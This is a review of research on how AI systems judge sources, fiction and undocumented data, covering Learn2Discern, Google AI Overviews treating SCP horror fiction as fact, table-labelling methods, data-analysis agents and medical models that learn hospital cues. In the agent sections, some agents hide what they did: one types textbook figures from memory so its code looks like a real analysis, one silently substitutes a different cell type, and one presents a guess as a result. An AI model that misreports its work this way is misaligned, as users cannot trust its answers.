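To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to shift its answer more for reliable sites. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' true reliability, so they were informative but far from perfect. The shifts in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.09 with true reliability and 0.46 with the models' own ratings.

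If a model misjudged the sites but followed its own ratings exactly, its shifts would correlate strongly with those ratings but hardly at all with true reliability. If it rated every site correctly but ignored its ratings, its shifts would correlate with neither. The measured values lie between these extremes, which suggests that the models both misjudged sites and only partly used their own ratings.

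The 0.46 correlation may overstate how much those judgments mattered, though. If reliability affected only the ratings, and only the ratings affected the shifts, the correlation between reliability and the shifts should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46 ≈ 0.19, but the measured value is 0.09. One possible reason is that the prompt gives the claim before it asks for the rating. A model might rate a site lower because its figure looks absurd, and reject the figure for the same reason. The ratings and shifts would then be correlated even if the site's identity had no influence. Researchers could check this by collecting the ratings before showing the models any claims.

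Asking for a rating is still an easy improvement, since a correlation of 0.09 is about three times the overall figure. Another prompt had models first check whether their original answer was correct, which helped them keep correct answers. A third had them treat the task as Bayesian updating, which improved source discernment but made them change their answers too readily and abandon more correct ones.

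The models had only the user's word that the site had made the claim, so the researchers also told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that a web search had confirmed the attribution, or presented the claim as a search result. Neither change improved source discernment. The researchers did not test a full search system, which would show the model whole pages instead of a single number.

### Newer models and clearer signs of reliability

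The newest model in Learn2Discern, GPT-5, came out more than a year before the leading models of late 2026. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested more recent models on a simpler distinction, between a fact and a report of it. The models estimated the probability of a conclusion before and after reading a new sentence that strengthened or weakened it. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The test presented the new sentence either as something else the models had learned or as something that "someone said".

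Jhang ran 15 combinations of model and settings, and the estimates moved in the right direction in all of them, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, including those with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimates moved 2 to 9 points less when the information was only something someone had said. These models treat hearsay as weaker evidence, but the speaker was unnamed, so the result doesn't show whether they would distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one.

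Models do respond to broader differences between sources. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred claims from institutions to conflicting claims from individuals and social media. But the preference reversed when a claim from a less credible source appeared several times.

Models also adjust their trust in a source when the input contains evidence of its reliability. In Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a 20-week log of river forecasts by two villagers, one of whom was right 18 times and the other 10. They then rated how likely a new forecast was to come true. All six gave it a higher probability when the better forecaster made it, with differences ranging from 15.5 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 41.1 for Qwen3.5. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, taking the records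 at face value would give probabilities of 90% and 50%, a difference of 40 points. Some models came close to this, but GPT-5's difference was about half as large, at 19.3 points.

GPT-5 showed almost no source discernment in Learn2Discern, but this can't be a general inability to weigh sources. In Guan's experiment, a model could work out the forecasters' accuracy from the prompt, whereas in Learn2Discern it had to recall what it knew about a site, and it may have known little about the obscure ones.

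Guan also tested how much a forecaster's good record affected the models' trust on other subjects. When the better forecaster blamed a fever on conditions in the goat pens, most models still trusted that forecaster more, but the record made almost no difference when the forecaster blamed spirits in the burial ground. This is sensible, because being right about rivers is weak evidence of knowing about spirits. It also suggests a limitation of Learn2Discern, which gives each site a single reliability score even though a site may be good on politics and poor on medicine.

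Turkish speakers can also mark reliability by choosing between two past-tense endings, one associated with events they vouch for and the other with hearsay. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) had 75 native speakers complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." or "According to the lady next door, the water ...". When people used one of the two endings, they chose the non-hearsay ending 68% of the time for trustworthy sources and 52% for untrustworthy ones. Ten language models, mostly small ones adapted to Turkish, did not reliably follow this pattern. With one prompt, Gemma 3's use of the non-hearsay ending fell as people's did, from 98.5% for trustworthy sources to 88.9% for untrustworthy ones, but another model moved significantly in the opposite direction, and several gave few usable answers.

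### Rejecting an answer and then adopting it

A model may fail to use even its own judgment of whether a claim is right. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured three abilities in separate trials on the same problems: finding an answer without help, judging whether a proposed answer is right, and answering when an outside source proposes an answer. They ran more than ten million trials with twelve models on eight subjects, from arithmetic to genetics.

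The gap between judging and adopting answers was largest for logical constraint problems, in which each of several statements is true or false and the answer must satisfy a list of conditions. If one condition is that A and B cannot both be true, an answer that makes both true is plainly wrong. Models that correctly rejected such an answer when asked to check it still adopted it in 93–100% of cases when it was presented as outside evidence. One model rejected every invalid answer in the checking trials and then adopted all of them. For scientific problems, the adoption rate reached 99.4%.

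The input contains everything needed to judge whether these answers are valid, which is not true of a news site's reliability. The models had shown that they could make this judgment, but they did not use it when answering. A prompt that combined checking and answering might help, but Kawada and Kellis found that longer deliberation reduced adoption only in the one model whose checks already influenced its answers.

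They describe the effect of outside evidence with a formula. Leaving out some details, it compares the proposed answer with any alternative:

odds after the evidence = (odds before)^w × strength of the evidence

A Bayesian reasoner has w = 1. A smaller w means that the model gives less weight to its prior, and in nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the right answer is 127, and that without the report the model would consider 127 a hundred times as likely as 137. With w = 1, the model switches to 137 only if the report favours 137 by a factor of more than 100. With w = 0.4, the factor needed falls to 100^0.4 ≈ 6.3.

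The source affected w as well as the strength of the evidence. Models kept more of their original view when a user proposed a number than when a tool reported the same number. They were also easier to persuade of mistakes they were already inclined to make, so a tool that shares a model's typical errors does more harm than one that makes random errors equally often. A single level of trust in the source could not account for this.

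Kawada and Kellis also looked for the verdict in the models' activations. In a Llama model, they found a direction from which they could read the verdict, but changing the activations along that direction barely affected the answer. In a Gemma model, the same kind of change did affect the answer. The Llama result supports van Duijn and colleagues' warning that a probe may decode information the model doesn't use.

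### Horror stories presented as fact

Judging a source's reliability assumes that the source is meant to be accurate. Fiction and satire are not, and a model that treats them as factual accounts has mistaken their genre. In June 2026, Harrison Dupré reported in the Futurism article *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were making this mistake. The fiction came from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative site whose writers invent monsters and haunted objects and describe them in the dry style of research files.

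A search for "SCP-565" produced an overview of a human head that crawls across the seabed using exposed brain matter as legs. It named the dead man, cited DNA and dental records, and directed users to the "official" document, but never mentioned fiction. The overview for SCP-426, a toaster that makes anyone who mentions it speak as if they were the toaster, began, "Hello, I am SCP-426". Harrison Dupré found at least 20 such cases. A few overviews hinted at the genre with words such as "lore" or "universe", but hardly any called the creatures fictional.

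Google could easily have recovered the context, since the SCP site has a prominent notice that its entries are fiction. It is harder to tell whether the system failed to infer the genre or inferred it and left it out. People often describe fictional events as if they were real. For example, they say that Hamlet kills Polonius without adding that neither man existed. Most people who search for an SCP number are probably fans who want that kind of summary. Some of the overviews used the word "lore", which suggests that they drew on information about the genre. To distinguish the two failures, one could search for "Is SCP-565 real?" and see whether the answer changes. Leaving out that the entry is fiction matters even if the system inferred the genre, because a frightened child who has just seen a video about the head may type only its number.

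Google did not respond to Futurism's questions, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026). The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, in *AI Overviews потрапив у пастку фанатської фантастики*, reports that Pranob Mehrotra of the technology site Digital Trends tried to reproduce Futurism's results. His search for SCP-565 produced no overview. Google's separate AI Mode, which answers in a chat, called SCP-565 a "fictional anomaly", and searches for other SCP entries did not confirm Futurism's findings either.

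Google may have corrected the problem after the report, but the failed attempt doesn't prove this, or that the original report was wrong. A missing overview doesn't show what the system would have written, and AI Mode is a different product. Overviews can also vary by chance. In *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that overviews of images changed even when it repeated the same search. Futurism's article includes screenshots of some answers but not the total number of searches, so it can't show how common the error was.

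Soon after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in 2024, one overview recommended using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google's 2024 post *AI Overviews* attributes such answers to sarcastic or "troll-y" posts on discussion forums. Another overview answered "How many rocks should I eat?" with material from a satirical article. A geological software company had republished the article on its website, which removed a strong clue that it was a joke. Hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, so the search engine had little else to find.

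Google responded by limiting the use of satire, humour and forum posts in overviews, and by showing no overview for some nonsensical searches. These measures reduce the number of jokes that reach the model, but they don't make it better at recognising them. They also help little when the search is about fiction. Someone who looks up SCP-565 needs a summary of the story that makes clear it is fictional, and removing fictional pages from the results would leave nothing to summarise.

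Authors can also exploit the same weakness. PC Gamer reported that the novelist Chuck Wendig, who has no cat, needed only weeks to get AI Overviews to display the claim that he had one that spoke limited Cantonese.

### Claims that the cited pages don't support

An overview can also be wrong about a serious source. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches on trending topics from the United States in March and April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers used the language model Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the pages the overview cited.

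The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, such as a statement that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella music festival. A cited page contradicted 2.7%, including a claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon; according to the source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted one another.

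WashU (2026), the researchers' university, describes the 11% total as an upper limit. The researchers did not collect pages from Reddit, YouTube and other social platforms, so they may have missed support there. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, about 5.3% of all claims would still lack support. Some weather forecasts and school closures had also changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. Mistakes by the checking model are a smaller concern. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with two, and in both cases the model had overstated the support for Google's claim.

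Unsupported claims were concentrated in certain overviews. The average overview contained about 13 claims, and 42% of overviews had no unsupported claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of overviews would have had none. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

Xu and colleagues measured the credibility of the cited sites with the score that Learn2Discern uses, which gives Reuters 1.0 and Facebook 0.41. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73 and all the links on the first page of results averaged 0.61, though the first three links scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. Google's search system can select credible sites even if the language model that writes the summary is poor at telling which sites are credible. But they found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with how accurately the overviews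 represented them, so choosing better sites would not stop overviews from misrepresenting their sources.

The audit would not have counted the SCP overviews as errors. The checking model would presumably have marked a sentence about a head that walks on its brain matter as supported, because it agrees with the page that describes the head. The audit can also count a true statement as unsupported, as it may well have done with the claim that AXS had tickets for Coachella. The 11% therefore measures how faithfully overviews reproduce their sources, not how often they mistake fiction or satire for fact.

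The distinction also affects how to correct an answer. Open MIC's *Google's AI Misinformation Risk* describes a German court case about missing support, in which an overview made connections that none of its linked pages contained. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, in a ruling that was not yet final. An automatic comparison with the linked pages could have caught that error before anyone read it. For the crawling head, the same comparison would have found a perfect match, and only checking the page's purpose could have revealed the mistake.

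## Tables without documentation

A web page usually consists of sentences, which give a reader some idea of what it is about. A table may have only short headings and numbers, and the people who made it often keep the explanation in a separate file or in their heads. This small invented table shows how much can be missing:

| clinic | n | wt |
|---|---|---|
| North | 30 | 20 |
| South | 10 | 40 |
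| East | 20 | 0 |

Suppose someone asks for the average wait. If "n" is the number of patients and "wt" is their average waiting time, the average over all patients is (30 × 20 + 10 × 40 + 20 × 0) / 60, or about 17. But East may have entered 0 because nobody there recorded waiting times. In that case, one can only calculate the average for the other two clinics, which is (30 × 20 + 10 × 40) / 40 = 25. Both readings are defensible. East has the shortest wait under the first, but if its times weren't recorded, the table doesn't show how long its patients waited.

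The headings are ambiguous too. "wt" could be short for weight. If it means waiting time, the unit could be minutes or days, and the wait could start when patients book or arrive. "n" could include patients who gave up and left. A data dictionary, a document that defines each column with its units and codes, would settle all of this, but many tables don't have one. In *TACO*, Cai, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined five large company datasets and found that over 95% of the columns had no description and more than 40% had abbreviations that were difficult to interpret.

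### Expanding abbreviated names

The obvious first step with an unfamiliar table is working out what its column names mean. *Columbo* (Cai, Sheen and Doan, 2025) describes a method that uses GPT-4o to turn names such as "eSal" into "employee salary". The method gives the model table and column names but no values, because companies often cannot share values for privacy reasons.

Columbo first uses GPT-4o to sort the tables into groups, 30 tables at a time, and to write a short summary of each table and each group. GPT-4o then expands column names in batches of ten, using the name of their table and the names and summaries of up to 100 related tables. It splits each column name into parts, expands each part and joins the results. Finally, Columbo collects the parts that GPT-4o expanded in more than one way, and GPT-4o decides whether one expansion should apply everywhere.

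The name of a table can prevent a wrong guess. GPT-4o may expand the column name RUSS_CD as "Russian code", but given the table name RUSSELL_INDEX, it can correctly expand it as "Russell code". An abbreviation can also have two correct meanings in the same collection. In a set of ecological tables, "cond" meant "condition" in records of trapped animals and "conductance" in a table about plant canopies. GPT-4o correctly decided not to use a single expansion for both.

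Cai and colleagues compared Columbo with NameGuess, an earlier method that shows the model only column names and a few examples. They also tested a reduced version of Columbo that kept its detailed instructions but used only column names as input. The table gives the share of names that each method expanded correctly, allowing for synonyms.

| Data | Columns scored | NameGuess | Columbo, column names only | Full Columbo |
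|---|---|---|---|---|
| City records | 8,881 | 81.5% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| Finance | 443 | 73.8% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| University | 1,561 | 63.2% | 69.3% | 92.2% |
| Sample business database | 824 | 72.6% | 73.1% | 93.3% |
| Ecology | 3,481 | 65.3% | 87.1% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement on the university and business data came from the table names and other context, which added more than 20 points. On the ecological data, context added less than four points, and most of the improvement came from the instructions, which include rules such as "do not add extra words". Without these rules, the full method scored only 63.6% on the ecological data, so much of its advantage there probably comes from giving answers in the expected form rather than from understanding the abbreviations better.

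The city records are a special case because a program created their abbreviations by dropping, shuffling or replacing letters. It shortened "medical" to "mmj", which nobody would do, so knowing how people usually abbreviate words is little help. People also struggled with these names, expanding 43.4% correctly in the original NameGuess study, compared with 69.3% for GPT-4.

The scores also leave out 349 of the 3,830 ecological columns (9%) because Cai and colleagues could not establish their meaning, even with the project's documentation. Examples are "x", "y" and "airtemp_hmp1_max", where they found no definition of "hmp". The researchers point out that they are not experts in the field, so some of these names may be clear to a specialist. But these are also the columns for which a model most needs to flag uncertainty, and Columbo's instructions prevent this by telling GPT-4o to give its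 single most likely expansion even when uncertain and not to mark anything as ambiguous. The 90.7% therefore measures how accurately the model expands names when the researchers know the answer, and does not measure whether it can identify names that are too unclear to expand.

Guesses of this quality can still save people a lot of work. The ecological data comes from a public repository whose staff were matching columns to a standard list of scientific concepts by hand. On a test set, automatic matching was less than 30% accurate with the abbreviated names and 83% accurate with Columbo's expansions and a trained matching program. The staff now check the program's suggestions and correct any mistakes.

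### Descriptions written for a search

An expanded column name may still be too short to be useful. In one scientific table, a column called "OI" holds the initials of the person who made each observation. Someone who wants to count observations per person could easily overlook the column even if it were named "observer initials". TACO, which builds on Columbo, writes descriptions meant to help people or programs find the right column.

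TACO first expands abbreviated column names across the whole dataset, so that each abbreviation keeps the same meaning. Without this step, a model wrongly gave "wt" two meanings, "witness" in "wt_species_code" and "weight" in "wt_stake". GPT-4o then writes a one-sentence description of each column and adds synonyms, keywords and questions that a user could answer with the column.

Next, TACO tests the description with a simulated search. The model writes three questions that a user might ask about the column, and a search program checks whether each question retrieves that column. If another column ranks first, TACO shows the model the competing descriptions, and the model rewrites its own to make it more distinctive. TACO keeps the new version only if it matches the questions better on average.

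Cai and colleagues compared TACO with a method that writes each description from a single prompt. Searches using TACO's descriptions returned the right column first more often, by 3 to 38 percentage points depending on the dataset. The share of searches with the right column in the top ten rose by up to 52 points.

However, a description can lead to the right column without explaining how to use it. "Average waiting time of patients at each clinic" would direct a search to the "wt" column in the invented table, but the user would still not know what East's zero means. TACO cannot supply this, because it doesn't see the values either. The simulated questions also depend on the model's interpretation, so if it has mistaken waiting times for weights, it will probably write questions about weights, and the wrong description will pass.

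An optional step partly addresses this problem. A model rates each expansion from 0 to 5 for how likely it is to be correct, and a person checks the ones with low ratings. TACO then uses the corrections to improve the expansions of related columns. This step won't catch wrong expansions that the model rates highly.

### Correct answers without the data

Companies and scientists increasingly want models to analyse tables as well as label them. For this they use agents, which are models that can write code, run it and decide what to do next. An agent may be able to answer a question correctly without the table, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it understood the table.

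*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions from three well-known tests of data analysis without the data files. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData, so the models kept more than half of their original scores on the last two. Some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since QRData includes multiple-choice questions, but others came from knowledge the models already had.

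One question in QRData is whether the variable "smoke" in a file is numerical or categorical. A model answered "categorical" without the file, because a column with this name usually records whether someone smokes. This assumption is reasonable and was correct here, but in another table "smoke" could be the number of cigarettes per day or the amount of smoke in the air.

Another question was whether more patients became free of pain after real or sham acupuncture. The agent looked for the data file, didn't find it, and recognised the trial as a common textbook example. It then typed the figures into its code from memory: 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group. The code correctly calculated 23% and 4%, so at a glance it looked like an ordinary analysis.

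Questions that an agent can answer without the files inflate its score. Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the files, and could have answered 36 of those without them. It got only 24 of the other 64 questions right, or 38%. That figure is a better guide than the overall 60% to how the agent would do with a company's private data, which does not appear in textbooks.

To correct for this, Nie and colleagues removed every question that at least three of five leading models answered correctly without the files. Accuracy on QRData then fell for every model they tested, by up to about 21%, and the drop was largest for small open models.

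They also wrote 90 new questions about biological data, on which the best model scored only 43%. For each of four models, they examined 50 failures and attributed 85–96% of them to misunderstandings of biological concepts, data or methods. In one case, GPT-5.1 had to compare two types of breast cell, LHS and LASP. It found columns called "LHS_sub" and "LASP_sub" and assumed that they identified the two types, but they held subtypes. The cell types were in another column, "author_cell_type". As a result, the agent compared the wrong groups of cells and named the wrong gene.

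### Assumptions missing from the answer

When the data doesn't fit the question, an agent has to make an assumption, and the user needs to know about it. One biological question was how much gene activity differs between blood and lung, but the file contained no cells labelled as blood. Qwen3-Coder identified this problem in its working and used lymph node cells instead. It then answered 0.1761 without mentioning the substitution.

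The correct answer in the key was 0.0668. The expert who wrote the key used spleen cells, which biologists often use as a substitute for blood. The question didn't mention the spleen, so the key also relies on an unstated assumption. An agent could have given a more useful reply by pointing out that the file has no blood cells, but the scoring required a single number.

In another case from Nie and colleagues, an agent was marked wrong for a defensible reading of its instructions. It had to delete passengers without a recorded cabin from a list and fill in missing ages with "the median age of all passengers". The agent calculated the median from the full list and got 28, but the answer key gives 36, the median after the deletions. The researchers classify this as a failure to follow instructions, although "all passengers" supports the agent's reading at least as well as the answer key's.

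A single answer can also be a guess without the reader knowing. In one task, GPT-5.1 had to find the gene that differed most between donors, but its program ran out of time before scoring any genes. The model gave the first gene on its list as the answer.

Researchers try to remove unclear questions from these tests, which are not designed to measure whether agents notice missing information. Nie and colleagues discarded ambiguous questions, though they missed some. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks they generated for *AgenticDataBench* only if the tasks passed clarity checks and had a verifiable answer. The best of 12 combinations of model and agent software scored 48.8% on the benchmark's 344 tasks. Agents therefore still make many mistakes when researchers have tried to make the instructions clear, but these scores don't measure what agents do when a definition is missing.

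Researchers could test this more directly by giving an agent the same table with and without its data dictionary. The table would include entries whose meaning changes the answer, like East's zero. The researchers could then count how often the agent without the dictionary states an assumption, gives both answers or asks for the definition.

### An average price with several definitions

Even a familiar term such as "average price" can be ambiguous. In *DAComp*, Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that compared a company's sales channels. It calculated each channel's sales and revenue correctly, but took a simple average of the prices when it should have weighted them by revenue. This led to misleading conclusions about which channels were profitable. The agent still received five of the six points for this part of the task, because the scoring counted the average as one mistake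 among several correct calculations.

Suppose a channel sold 100 units at $10 and 10 units at $40 (these numbers are invented). The simple average of the two prices is $25. Dividing the total revenue of $1,400 by the 110 units gives about $12.73, which is what customers paid per unit on average. Weighting each price by the revenue it brought in gives about $18.57. Lei and colleagues call the correct method "revenue-weighted", which literally describes the calculation that gives $18.57, though people might also use the term for the one that gives $12.73. An agent needs to know which figure the company means by "average price", and it may not be able to tell from the sales records alone.

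They class this error as a calculation failure, the type that accounted for about 59% of failures in their analysis tasks. Some errors in this category may therefore be misunderstandings of what a number should measure.

DAComp often accepts more than one definition. Its 100 analysis tasks have an average of 5.7 parts, with about two accepted methods per part. In a sample marking scheme, an agent earns a point for defining and calculating a company's market share, which it can measure by sales or by orders. This is fairer than requiring one hidden definition, but it also lets an agent score well with a definition that the company doesn't use.

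### A fall in sales at the Spring Festival

Sometimes the definitions are clear, but a reader needs to know what was happening at the time to interpret the numbers. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier agent, AgentPoirot, analysed regional sales in China and attributed a sharp fall in the north in early February to random variation. The fall coincided with the Spring Festival, when many businesses close.

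The table gave the place and the date, so the agent only had to connect them with a public holiday to find this explanation. It would also need the year, because the festival follows the lunar calendar and its date in January or February changes from year to year. Otherwise, a comparison with the same week of the previous year could show another apparent rise or fall in sales.

In a second example, AgentPoirot criticised a marketing campaign because few people who saw it bought anything. The company had designed the campaign to build its brand over a longer period, so immediate sales were a poor measure of success. A calendar or a web search could explain the February sales, but the agent would probably need the company's internal plans or an answer from somebody who worked on the campaign to learn its purpose.

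DataSage tries to fill in missing background with web searches. It first asks a model whether the data and the model's own knowledge are sufficient. If not, it writes three search queries and uses the results. On 100 business datasets, its findings scored 0.353 for similarity to reference findings, compared with 0.332 without this step and 0.328 for AgentPoirot. The gain is small. The two examples about AgentPoirot also don't show how often agents miss such explanations. All of these systems used GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

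### What the values can reveal

Columbo and TACO work without the values in a table, but an agent that can read the whole table can check its interpretation against those values. Impossible values are the clearest evidence. For example, a 14 in a column of dates shows the order of day and month, because it can't be a month. A temperature of −999 °C must be a code or an error, because it is below absolute zero. Newborn babies' weights of about 3,400 must be in grams. If every entry in a price column equals revenue divided by units sold, somebody calculated the prices that way.

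Codes are harder to detect when they are also possible values. Sun and colleagues mention that analysts often replace missing values with −1. In a column of ages, −1 is clearly not an age, but in a column of profits or winter temperatures it could be real. East's zero is ambiguous for the same reason. More data might help. A single zero among months of ordinary waits would suggest a missing entry, and individual records could show whether patients really were seen at once.

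Other columns can also reveal records missing from a count. In another case from Lei and colleagues, an agent had to select job advertisements by the education they required. It searched the education requirements column and found 9,073, but the correct total was 11,838 because some advertisements gave the requirement only in the job description. The agent could have discovered the problem by reading a few descriptions.

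Some information is missing from the table or appears only in a form that outsiders cannot interpret. One ecological table in the Columbo study is named "2006_JD_SnowShrub", where "JD" refers to the person who uploaded the data. Knowledge of ecology would not reveal that. If the clinics in the invented table left out patients who gave up waiting, the remaining numbers could look normal. An agent that knows how clinics work could suspect the omission, but only someone who knows how these clinics collected the data could confirm it.

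## Hospital records and scans

Medical records can mislead if they leave out context, such as which patients gave up waiting at a clinic or how a hospital's doctors treated each patient. The systems that learn from such records, or from X-rays and microscope slides, are often not language models, and they give a risk or a diagnosis without writing out any assumptions that a person could check.

### Asthma and the missing treatment

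In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One of its programs produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The lower death rate was real, but these patients had already received the care that the project wanted to allocate.

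Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die with ordinary care. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the recorded death rate is 5% for asthma patients and 10% for everyone else. A model trained on these records learns to predict half the risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital then sends asthma patients home because of this prediction, 20% of them die, four times as many as the model predicted.

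The 5% is a weighted average over contexts, like the probabilities in the example of the dates:

P(death | asthma) = 5% × P(intensive care | asthma) + 20% × P(ordinary care | asthma)

In the records, the weights are 1 and 0 because of the hospital's policy. Acting on the model's prediction changes the policy, which changes the weights.

More records from the same hospitals would only make the 5% estimate more precise. None of the 46 features described the treatment, but even a treatment column would not help if no asthma patient had received ordinary care. If a few had, they were probably the mildest cases, so their death rate would also be too low. Assigning care at random would reveal the true risk, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical.

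The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have learned a similar pattern about pregnant women, who might also have received unusually intensive treatment. The researchers therefore chose a simpler, less accurate model for use with patients.

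Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a model that is both accurate and readable. It gives each feature its own score, adds a few scores for pairs of features, and converts the total into a risk. Doctors can see every score on a graph. The score for asthma was negative, which lowered the predicted risk, and an expert could set it to zero or make it positive. The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

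Another graph showed that the heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of the patients, and that nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 when the rate was normal or when they hadn't measured it, a code that is easy to misread without documentation.

Even when a model is readable, people need to know what to expect to notice its errors. The asthma score looked wrong to people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the graph contained no information about intensive care. It also didn't show the correct score, which has to come from medical knowledge or other data.

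Whether the original score is wrong also depends on what the model is used for. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and the records show this correctly.

### X-rays that reveal their hospital

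The pneumonia records lacked context that the model needed, whereas X-rays can contain clues to their origin that a model can misuse. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

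A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

The AUC of 0.931 was misleading, however. The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. In the pooled scans, most comparisons paired a Mount Sinai patient who had pneumonia with an NIH patient who did not, so a network could often rank the two correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

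A network trained to identify which hospital a scan came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH scans, 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans and 95.6% of Indiana scans. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right differed between hospitals. But covering the markers would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH scan were enough to identify it.

Suppose a shadow on the lung is five times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow then has about a 72% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 6% chance at the NIH. A network that can identify the hospital can use the right starting rate for each. In Indiana, the correct probability is about 5%, but if something in the picture resembles a Mount Sinai scan, the network may start from 34% and arrive at 72%. If the network made a mistake of the same size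 for every Indiana patient, their ranking, and therefore the AUC, would not change. The AUC falls when some Indiana scans resemble Mount Sinai's more than others do for reasons unrelated to the lungs.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by selecting groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

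| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a scan's hospital predicted disease, the better the networks did on scans from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on scans from Indiana. This is stronger evidence that relying on the hospital as a cue hurts performance elsewhere than the first network's fall from 0.931 to 0.815, because that network still did better in Indiana than networks trained on scans from only one hospital (0.725 and 0.756). The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, since only 39 scans there showed pneumonia.

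In most of the earlier cases, a model went wrong by missing the context or not using it. These networks could infer the hospital almost perfectly and evidently used that information, but this made them worse at reading scans from elsewhere. To answer correctly, a system has to infer where the data came from, what that source implies for the question, and whether the implication still holds where people use the system.

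Pneumonia rates differed partly because the labels meant different things. Most Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to move, so more patients there probably did have pneumonia. But the Mount Sinai labels also counted scans where a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Developing a separate model for each hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 scans came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

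### Hospital signatures in newer models

Many medical image models are now foundation models, which developers train on large image collections and reuse for many tasks. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, which a small classifier uses to make a diagnosis. The features can also reveal which hospital an image came from. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for microscope images of tissue, using samples from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute involved in the study, classifiers could identify the hospital from the features with 88–98% accuracy.

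Scanners leave similar traces in other kinds of images. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports 99–100% accuracy at telling four scanners apart for 11 hematology models. With chest X-rays, a classifier in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) correctly identified the scanner's manufacturer 86% of the time and the institution 47%. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 32% of the time for manufacturer and 20% for institution.

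A model may hold such information without relying on it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the site of a brain scan could be predicted even from a degraded version of the image. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), the features of three chest X-ray models revealed patients' age, race and sex, but patients whose features revealed more of this information were no more vulnerable to privacy leaks. This finding about privacy doesn't rule out worse diagnoses for some groups.

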